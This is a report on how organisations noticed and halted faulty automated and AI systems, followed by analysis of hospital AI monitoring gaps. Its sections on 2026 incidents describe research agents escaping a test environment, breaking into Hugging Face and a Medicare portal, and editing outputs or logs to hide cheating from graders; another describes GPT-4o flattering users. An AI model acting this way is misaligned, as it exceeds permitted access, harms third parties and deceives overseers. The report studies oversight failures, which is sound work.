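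Yet an organisation's size is a poor measure of the harm its systems can do. A vendor with 20 employees may supply 200 hospitals, and a patient at a small clinic needs a correct diagnosis as much as anyone else. If hundreds of small banks buy the same credit model, a fault in it could affect more borrowers than a fault in one large bank's model, even though each small bank is below the $30 billion line. The SEC's approach makes sense because a small broker's faulty orders reach the same market as a large broker's.

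Relief from paperwork is easier to defend than relief from monitoring. A small developer can send the authorities a shorter form without making its system more dangerous, and the Omnibus still requires it to keep the same level of protection. Excusing a small bank from regular checks also saves it money, but its customers bear part of the risk that a model will fail unnoticed.

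## What happened when organisations restricted or stopped a system?

The most detailed public record of a system halted too late concerns Knight Capital, a stockbroker that the SEC fined $12 million in 2013. Later cases involve house-price forecasts, a chatbot, welfare software and AI agents. In several of them, someone received a warning well before the worst harm, and most of the delay came after the warning.

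### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, which used no machine learning, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A new type of order would switch on this function, which no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded.

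According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1 an internal system began sending staff automatic emails that identified an error. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half before the market opened to find the fault, about twice as long as the failure lasted.

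After the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and no control blocked orders that exceeded it. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Before they had found it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made matters worse by setting off the old function there too.

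Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight had to pay a fine and hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, trading limits and incident procedures. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the market access rule.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to carry out such a review. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight fixed only that problem. One of its trading groups also already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their loss limits, but the router had nothing similar.

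### Zillow, 2021

Knight could see its positions growing within minutes, whereas Zillow, a US property website, had to wait months to learn whether its forecasts were right. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, so each purchase depended on a forecast of the sale price.

In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*. About two weeks later, on November 2, it closed the home-buying business and gave a different reason. Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021). Online Marketplaces' *A "Tough Day" at Zillow as Rich Barton Drops iBuying Bombshell* concluded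 that the problems were much more serious than the first explanation had suggested.

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. It was therefore buying thousands of homes before it knew how its earlier purchases had turned out. The home-buying programme lost about $304 million that quarter because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow could stop buying in a day, but it expected closing the programme to take several quarters. It had about 7,000 homes left to sell, for $2.8 billion, and planned to cut 25% of its more than 6,400 jobs.

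Zillow seems to have discovered the problem from its own results. Its explanations do not make clear how far the loss was due to poor forecasts, a volatile market or a decision to buy too quickly. A cap on the number of unsold homes it held would have limited the loss whatever the cause, but would also have slowed the business's growth.

### The GPT-4o update, 2025

OpenAI was able to reverse a faulty update within days because it still had the previous version. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the problem, including cases in which the model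 supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of good advice. The user trial was unlikely to reveal it, because people often rate a model highly when it agrees with them. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

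Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they could clearly see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days. The main harm was to users who may have acted on bad advice, which is much harder to measure than Knight's trading losses.

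OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and block a release for bad behaviour, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the figures looked good. It had set no numerical limit that required a rollback. OpenAI mentions both internal signals and user feedback in its account, so it is hard to tell how quickly it would have acted without the complaints.

### Cancelled government systems

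Some government agencies have taken years to stop a harmful system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. It covers any technology designed to help or replace human decision-making, so some of the systems may have used fixed rules instead of machine learning.

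Agencies had already put 31 of the systems into use. They dropped another nine after a pilot and three during development, and the other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance. The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, an average of 2.4 per system.

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
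| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 | 5% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor in cancellations, but the counts do not show whether officials' doubts came before or after media coverage. Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge. Outside pressure therefore seems to have mattered a great deal once a system was running.

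Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years. It wrongly identified thousands of people as overpaid, and they had to prove that they owed nothing. The government kept the scheme going even after reviews, press reports and legal challenges had made the harm clear.

The study's closest case to a routine halt comes from the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which tested a predictive policing system called PRECOBS. The state invited independent experts to review the trial, and their findings contributed to its decision not to adopt the system. Redden and colleagues recommend this as good practice. The decision was not quick, since they date the state's use of PRECOBS from 2015 to 2019.

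### Amsterdam's welfare model, 2023

Amsterdam also measured a system in a trial and then dropped it. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications by how likely they were to need investigation. When an application scored high, investigators could demand the applicant's bank statements or visit their home, but the application was not automatically rejected. The city wanted the model to reduce the number of investigations, find more applications with errors, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

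The first objections came from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. Two months later, the city's first test showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed the weight of different cases in the training data, which removed much of this gap, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

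Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the pilot, which ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 live applications. The model's bias had reversed, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also led to more investigations but barely improved the chance that an investigation would find a problem.

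The city could have fixed part of this by raising the model's threshold, which would have reduced the number of investigations. The model sent applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that this threshold was probably too low. More than half the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The new bias had no simple fix, and the project's manager wanted about 12 more months to work on the model.

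In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. He based the decision on measured results, but the prospect of criticism also influenced it. He told the city council that a heavily biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. Dutch politicians had reason to be careful, because the national government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving an algorithm that looked for childcare benefit fraud.

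After ending the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who, by its own earlier analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The two accounts disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced them. If so, the city could not compare the two and dropped the model without knowing whether caseworkers were fairer.

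### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No customer was using these agents, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The case is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI oversaw its research than of how it oversees its products. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates when its staff or monitors noticed something wrong.

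| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Did not stop the activity |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken over an internal service, which then failed | Took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on July 7 |
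| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Began an investigation |
| July 20 | Evidence linking its agents to the break-in | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI stopped the tests 55 days after the first warning and 23 days after on-call staff had let the tests continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time what the agents' messages meant. An alert about hacking is probably easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. Hindsight also makes the June 27 decision to let the tests continue look worse, and judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the responders had correctly dismissed.

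Hugging Face identified the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected and contained an intrusion by AI agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. OpenAI's original announcement (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally but did not mention the warnings in May and June.

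Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for more information, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI later published its technical report. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

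Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test completely, cut off network access and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the prototype model behind most of the activity. An organisation can halt a system completely only if it knows where every copy is running, and OpenAI's staff had missed another version from the same family in the first round of shutdowns. OpenAI shut that version down on July 29.

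The agents had reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials, and the company had to rebuild the affected computers. Its responders tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead used a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

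Both companies changed how they handle alerts. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face now pages someone within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the June test would have stopped unless someone could show that it was safe to continue.

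OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but an incident is easier to catch once its details are known. The investigation also found that models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the observed attempts changed the logs OpenAI's monitors relied on, which supports keeping records that an agent cannot edit.

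### The Medicare portal, 2026

Another OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to the responsible agency to September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

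Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after the notice. He said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026), but *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

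The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to discover the access and then to report it. Reporting deadlines can shorten only the time to report. To discover such access sooner, a developer has to monitor what its agents do outside its own network, because the owner of the other system may not notice the agents.

### Who noticed, and what led to the halt

The table compares the five cases in which an organisation stopped a particular system and the dates are known in some detail.

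| Case | First known warning | Who had it | Time until action | Basis for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Automatic error emails | Staff, who did not read them | About 2¼ hours | Judgement during the crisis |
| Zillow | Losses on homes | Apparently management | Two weeks from pause to closure | Business judgement |
| GPT-4o | Testers' doubts before release | Staff | Three days from the start of the release to the first fix | Judgement, amid complaints |
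| Smart Check | Objections in March 2022 | Advisory council | 20 months | Pilot results and expected criticism |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents' messages and internet access | Staff | 55 days | Evidence of harm to another company |

Insiders had the first known warning in at least three of the five cases, but outsiders did more to turn warnings into action. Users complained about GPT-4o, and Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI understand what its agents had done. Waymo's cars had been entering closed freeway lanes for weeks in autumn 2026 before California's regulator ordered them off the freeways.

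None of the five halts seems to have followed a binding trigger. Amsterdam came closest, because it had decided beforehand to judge the pilot on bias and accuracy, but its staff and the responsible official could still disagree about whether the results required a halt or another year of work. Binding triggers would not necessarily have helped in every case. A limit on complaints might have caught the GPT-4o update sooner, but nobody had thought to measure sycophancy before its release.

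Ample resources did not ensure control. Knight was one of the largest brokers in the US market, and OpenAI had monitoring software and responders on call. Money helped with some tasks, such as reversing the GPT-4o update in a day and reconstructing the effects of thousands of agents' actions. But some of the missing precautions were cheap. The SEC found that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented Knight's failure. OpenAI could have paused a test on June 27 without better software, because its responders had already traced the alert to that test.

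### What the public record leaves out

Most of these cases became public because they went badly. The SEC investigated Knight, Zillow had to report its losses to investors, and millions of people could see how ChatGPT was behaving. A hospital that suspends a model for two days because a data feed has failed has little reason to tell anyone outside.

This selection can badly distort how often outside pressure appears to cause halts. Suppose organisations halt 1,000 systems in a year, 900 of them routinely and 100 under outside pressure. If 2% of the routine halts and 60% of the pressured ones become public, the public record will contain 18 routine halts and 60 pressured ones. Outside pressure will then appear to cause 77% of halts when it causes 10%.

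Redden and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because they asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites, which made them more likely to find systems that had attracted attention. They acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Their search method therefore partly explains the high share of cases with critical press coverage.

The two best-documented halts that followed a planned evaluation, in Baden-Württemberg and Amsterdam, ended trials. A trial is easier to stop than a system that staff have relied on for years, so these cases show only that an orderly halt is possible under favourable conditions. Routine halts of systems in full use also happen, but few are publicly documented. For example, the SEC mentioned only in a footnote that Knight's other trading group used an automatic shutdown.

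## How far do smaller deployers lag behind large ones?

A smaller organisation may be less likely than a large one to use machine learning, less likely to monitor the models it uses, or less able to halt one that goes wrong. These three gaps are easy to confuse. A clinic that uses no models lags in adoption, but it has nothing to monitor or halt.

US hospitals are a good place to compare adoption with monitoring. Their trade association surveys them every year about information technology, and since 2023 it has asked whether they use predictive models and whether they test those models on their own data. The hospitals range from remote ones with fewer than 25 beds to members of national chains.

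### The gap in adoption

In a September 2025 data brief, ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed the 2024 survey, which 51% of hospitals answered. It found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic patient records, counting conventional statistical models as well as machine learning. The share was 86% among hospitals in a multi-hospital group and 37% among independent hospitals. It was 96% among hospitals with at least 400 beds and 59% among those with fewer than 100.

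Among US hospitals, belonging to a group seems to matter more than size. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) combined the 2023 and 2024 surveys and adjusted for size, ownership, location and record supplier. Hospitals in groups were 27 percentage points more likely than independents to use predictive models, while large hospitals were 15 points more likely than small ones.

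By 2025, generative AI had overtaken predictive AI in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. It describes the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure of 31.5%, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), covered only tools integrated with the patient record. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so adoption of integrated tools nearly doubled.

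On the same basis, hospitals' use of predictive AI appears to have fallen from 71% to 57%. So many hospitals are unlikely to have switched off their models in a year. The wording of the question changed, and Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas ONC excluded those answers.

The gap between hospitals in groups and independent hospitals is narrower for generative AI than for predictive AI. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in groups were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were 8 points less likely than others to use predictive AI, with no clear difference for generative AI. The most common generative tool, used at 73% of hospitals, drafts the doctor's notes from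 the audio of a consultation.

Small hospitals are therefore closest to large ones in adopting tools that draft notes, which are harder to check than risk scores because there is often no later outcome to compare a note with.

AI use also varied with hospital finances and local deprivation. The fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to use predictive AI and 11 points more likely to use generative AI. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were about 6 points less likely to use either.

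### The gap in monitoring

The 2023 survey provides early national figures on how hospitals check their models. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis of the survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, which found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

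The 44% appears to count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models for bias. In ONC's figures for the same year, 44% of hospitals did so and another 29% checked some or a few. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, local evaluation was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to groups.

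Unlike the 2023 survey, the 2024 survey covered checks on models already in use. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% had done so for most or all. Another 18% did not know, which leaves about 3% that said they had checked none.

The table shows ONC's 2024 results by type of hospital. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

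| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Checked accuracy | Checked for bias | Monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| In a group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
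| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |

ONC does not define the percentages in the last three columns, but they fit the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models. Weighting the 38% and 62% for monitoring by the number of users of each type gives about 58%, which matches the national figure.

The monitoring gap is 24 points between independent hospitals and hospitals in groups, but only 12 points between the smallest and largest hospitals. These comparisons overlap because many independent hospitals are also small and rural, and ONC did not adjust the monitoring figures for this overlap.

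The gap in accuracy checks also widened between 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals in groups that checked accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals that did so fell from 44% to 41%. Only about 170 independents in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so the small fall among them could be due to chance. The rise among hospitals in groups is too large to be due to chance, unless a few big groups changed their answers for all their hospitals.

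The survey may overstate the groups' lead. It asks whether a hospital has evaluated its models on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small member hospital can answer yes if head office tested the model on the whole group's patients. A central test is much better than none, but it can miss local differences. For example, hospitals needed widely different thresholds for Epic's updated sepsis model.

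Large organisations are not a very high standard for comparison. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes interviews with 25 health-system executives. Of these, 23 said their organisation evaluated bought AI tools before using them, but only 11 said they had a data platform or other environment in which to test them. Some found validation difficult when the AI was embedded in a vendor's platform.

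The hospitals that adopt AI fastest do not always check it most. Everson and colleagues counted how many of three practices (checking accuracy, checking for bias and monitoring after introduction) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. About a third of hospitals with such models applied none, and 47% applied all three. Among hospitals that applied only one, 61% already had generative AI in their patient records, compared with 40% of those that applied all three, though many of the latter planned to introduce it within a year. The share was lowest, at 28%, among hospitals that applied none, so less checking did not consistently go with faster adoption.

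The 2024 monitoring figures date from before most hospitals had generative AI. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked about monitoring again, this time separately for predictive and generative models. Richwine and colleagues used that survey but reported only on adoption, uses and where the tools came from. The monitoring results do not appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether monitoring has kept up with the rapid spread of generative tools.

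### Why the gaps need separating

Multiplying the shares for adoption and monitoring shows what a typical 100 hospitals of each type were doing in 2024.

| Out of 100 hospitals | Independent | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Used no predictive AI | 63 | 14 |
| Used it and monitored most or all models | 14 | 53 |
| Used it but did not report monitoring most models | 23 | 33 |

The nearly fourfold gap in monitoring in the table's middle row arises partly because hospitals in groups were 2.3 times as likely as other hospitals to use predictive AI at all. Among hospitals that used it, those in groups were 1.6 times as likely to monitor most of it, which is still a substantial gap.

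The 63 independent hospitals without predictive AI are not failing at oversight. A hospital that relies on nurses' rounds and a paper warning score has no model that can drift and no alert to switch off. Its patients may miss the benefits of a good warning system, but that is a problem of access to technology, which more monitoring would not solve.

Such a hospital still needs to be sure it has no AI. The 2024 question covered only models connected to the patient record. In 2025, more hospitals reported using AI outside the record (72%) than inside it (66%), and neither figure is likely to include chatbots that staff use through personal accounts.

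The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to patient safety. It shows the share of hospitals that use models without reporting that they monitor most of them. This share is lower among independent hospitals because fewer of them use models at all. An independent hospital that does use predictive AI is more likely than one in a group to leave it unmonitored. But because more than two-thirds of US hospitals belong to groups, about three-quarters of the hospitals in the bottom row are group members.

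Even this count gives every hospital equal weight, however many models it uses. A hospital that leaves ten of its 40 models unmonitored still counts as monitoring "most" of them, while a hospital that leaves one of its two unmonitored does not. Counting unmonitored models, or the patients they affect, would probably attribute more of the problem to large hospitals.

Comparisons of businesses, banks, local governments or countries also need to separate adoption from monitoring among users. Suppose a survey found that 40% of large banks and only 5% of small ones monitored a machine-learning model. If 50% of large banks and 6% of small ones used such models, monitoring would be about equally common among users, and adoption would explain nearly all of the difference. The hospital percentages should not be applied to other industries. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% get at least some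 of it from the company that supplies their patient records system, and many small hospitals belong to a group and can use a larger organisation's staff. A small bank or town council may have no such supplier or group to rely on.

### The gap in the ability to halt

The hospital survey has no questions about restricting or halting a system, so it cannot show whether small hospitals are worse at stopping a faulty model. The American Hospital Association (2026) did not fill this gap when it added AI agents to the questionnaire, though it kept the questions about monitoring.

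The closest survey question was about who is accountable for evaluating models. In 2024, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI named more than one person or body, and a quarter named four. The most common answer was a committee or task force for predictive AI, at 66%, and 3% named nobody. These answers do not show whether any of those people may switch a model off, or whether they can be reached at night. ISACA's poll covered halting, but its overall figures cannot show a gap between small and large deployers.

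It is unclear whether smaller deployers lag behind large ones or the reverse. A small hospital with one warning model may have an IT manager who can turn it off in a minute without consulting anyone. A large hospital may first need to find every ward and every other model that depends on the same software. But the large hospital is more likely to have someone on call at 2 a.m., while the small one may have to wait for the vendor's help desk to open.

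Weak evidence suggests that small hospitals are less prepared to account for the AI they use. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* describes a survey of 182 hospital leaders in late 2025. Of those at organisations with one or two facilities, 15% were highly confident they could give regulators or insurers a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days, compared with 22% overall. The Advisory Board (2025) reports from the same survey that small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT, quality and safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large health systems.

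Black Book is a market research firm, and the 15% is about 11 people. An audit trail also helps explain a failure afterwards, which is different from being able to stop one.

### How reliable are the hospital figures?

The survey question covers "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model only once, six months after introducing it, could answer yes. The 58% is therefore probably an upper estimate of the share of hospitals that regularly monitor most of their models.

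The answers are also self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, who may be describing the work of their own department. Huang and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember, interpret the questions differently or give answers that make their hospital look good. If large and small hospitals exaggerate equally, the gap between them could still be about right. But if large hospitals are more likely to have a written monitoring policy, they may also be more likely to report that policy as actual practice, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

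Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. A similar share, 18%, did not know whether anyone monitored the models, and these may largely be the same hospitals. Some respondents may have been the wrong people to ask. But if no one at a hospital knows who developed its model, the hospital would not know whom to contact when the model fails.

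Large groups can distort the results in another way. For-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, reported similar rates for accuracy checks (83%), bias checks (83%) and monitoring (81%). The rates for non-profit hospitals varied more, at 72%, 55% and 56%. One explanation is that a few head offices gave the same answers for many hospitals. If so, the for-profit figures reflect a handful of decisions about oversight rather than hundreds of separate ones.

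For-profit hospitals may also be less willing to answer surveys. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* reports that 58% of non-profit and government hospitals responded to a separate hospital survey with questions on AI, compared with 31% of hospitals owned by private equity firms and 25% of other for-profit hospitals.

Non-response is a particular problem for comparisons by size. Everson and colleagues' figures imply that about 37% of independent hospitals answered the AI questions in 2024, compared with 55% of hospitals in groups. The researchers gave more weight to the types of hospital that were less likely to respond. This corrects for having too few independents in the sample, but not for differences between the independents that answered and those that did not. For example, hospitals without staff to look after their models may also lack staff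 to fill in a long questionnaire.

Suppose the independent hospitals that did not respond used predictive AI as often as those that did, but only 19% of those users monitored most of their models, half the share among respondents. The true share among all independent users would then be about 26% instead of 38%. If the figure for hospitals in groups was accurate, the monitoring gap would be 36 points, 50% larger than the one ONC reported.

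## Why is oversight harder for smaller deployers, and what would help?

Among US hospitals with predictive AI, independent hospitals are less likely than members of hospital groups to monitor it. Money is only part of the reason. Even with an unlimited budget, a small hospital would have too few patients to notice quickly that a model was getting worse, and it would still depend on its vendor for logs and settings. Some remedies help an organisation see a fault but don't help it decide what to do or carry out that decision.

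### Too few cases

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 80% at approval, and the hospital wants to know if this falls to 70%. Only patients with confirmed sepsis count, because the others reveal nothing about how many cases the model misses. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases needed (N):

N = ((a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

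Here p₀ is the baseline sensitivity, 0.80, and p₁ is the lower value, 0.70. The values of a and b come from the standard normal curve. Setting a to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if sensitivity has not changed, and setting b to 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only a fall.

N = ((1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458) / 0.10)² ≈ 109

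NIST also describes a correction that accounts for cases coming in whole numbers, which raises this figure to about 119. The table does not include that correction.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Hospital system with 1,000 cases a year | Hospital with 50 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 11 days | 7 months |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 40 days | 2 years 2 months |
| 80% to 75% | 419 | 5 months | 8 years 5 months |

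The vendor may well replace the model before the small hospital has enough cases to test it. These times are also optimistic, because the formula assumes that the hospital knows its baseline exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the baseline from its own patients, a two-sample test requires about 231 cases before the change and 231 after it. At 50 cases a year, collecting all 462 would take more than nine years.

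Outcomes can also arrive late. *Validation is not enough*, a study of four AI systems in clinical use, found that outcomes in acute care were typically available within hours or days, but those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks. That delay could lengthen the large system's 40-day wait by half, but it would make little difference to a hospital that already has to wait two years.

A small hospital can do several things without outside help. It can tolerate more false alarms, since an alarm of this kind leads only to a review. Accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5% cuts the number of cases needed from 109 to 53, about a year's worth. The hospital can also read the record of every patient the model missed. At 50 cases a year and 80% sensitivity, there are only ten a year, and a doctor might notice that six of them came from the same ward. Checks on inputs don't require outcome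 data, so a small hospital can detect a broken laboratory feed as quickly as a large one.

The shortage of cases is also much less serious for tools that draft text. A sepsis model at a small hospital gets a real case about once a week, but a tool that drafts doctors' notes produces one to check at every appointment. Detecting a rise in the share of notes with a serious error from 5% to 15% requires 44 notes by the same formula, or 54 with the correction. Reading 54 notes at five minutes each takes four and a half hours, and a clinic may not have a doctor with that much free time.

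### How pooling can hide a local fault

Twenty hospitals with 50 sepsis cases a year each have 1,000 in total. If a faulty update lowered the model's sensitivity to 70% at all of them, they could detect it in 40 days by pooling their data. This is the main argument for pooling, and it is strong for any fault that reaches every site.

Suppose that only one of the 20 hospitals changes a blood test, and sensitivity there falls to 70%. The pooled figure drops from 80% to 79.5%. Detecting such a small change would take almost 40,000 cases, or 40 years, so the hospital would find the fault much sooner by itself. Even if the model missed every sepsis patient at that hospital, pooled sensitivity would fall only to 76%, and the group would need about eight months to detect the drop.

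A shared registry therefore has to report each site's results separately. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs the Assess-AI registry, which tracks how often an AI tool's result agrees with the radiologist's report. It compares each site with national benchmarks and with similar facilities. Similarity takes account of region, type of facility, trauma level and whether the site is urban or rural, according to the registry's home page, ACR's *Assess*. The registry also has a national dashboard, but it combines every participating site and every vendor (ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*), so a hospital that looked only at the dashboard would learn very little about its own scanner.

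Separate results for each site give a small hospital a better baseline, which saves it years of collecting its own data, but they don't give it any more cases. Testing 20 sites separately also produces more false alarms, just as charting many inputs does.

Grouping sites by a suspected cause is often better than analysing each site alone or pooling them all. Assess-AI records each site's imaging equipment, protocols and software version. If five of the 20 hospitals had bought the same new machine, an analyst could combine their 250 cases a year and detect a fall to 70% in just over five months. But somebody would have to suspect the machine first, or try several groupings and accept more false alarms.

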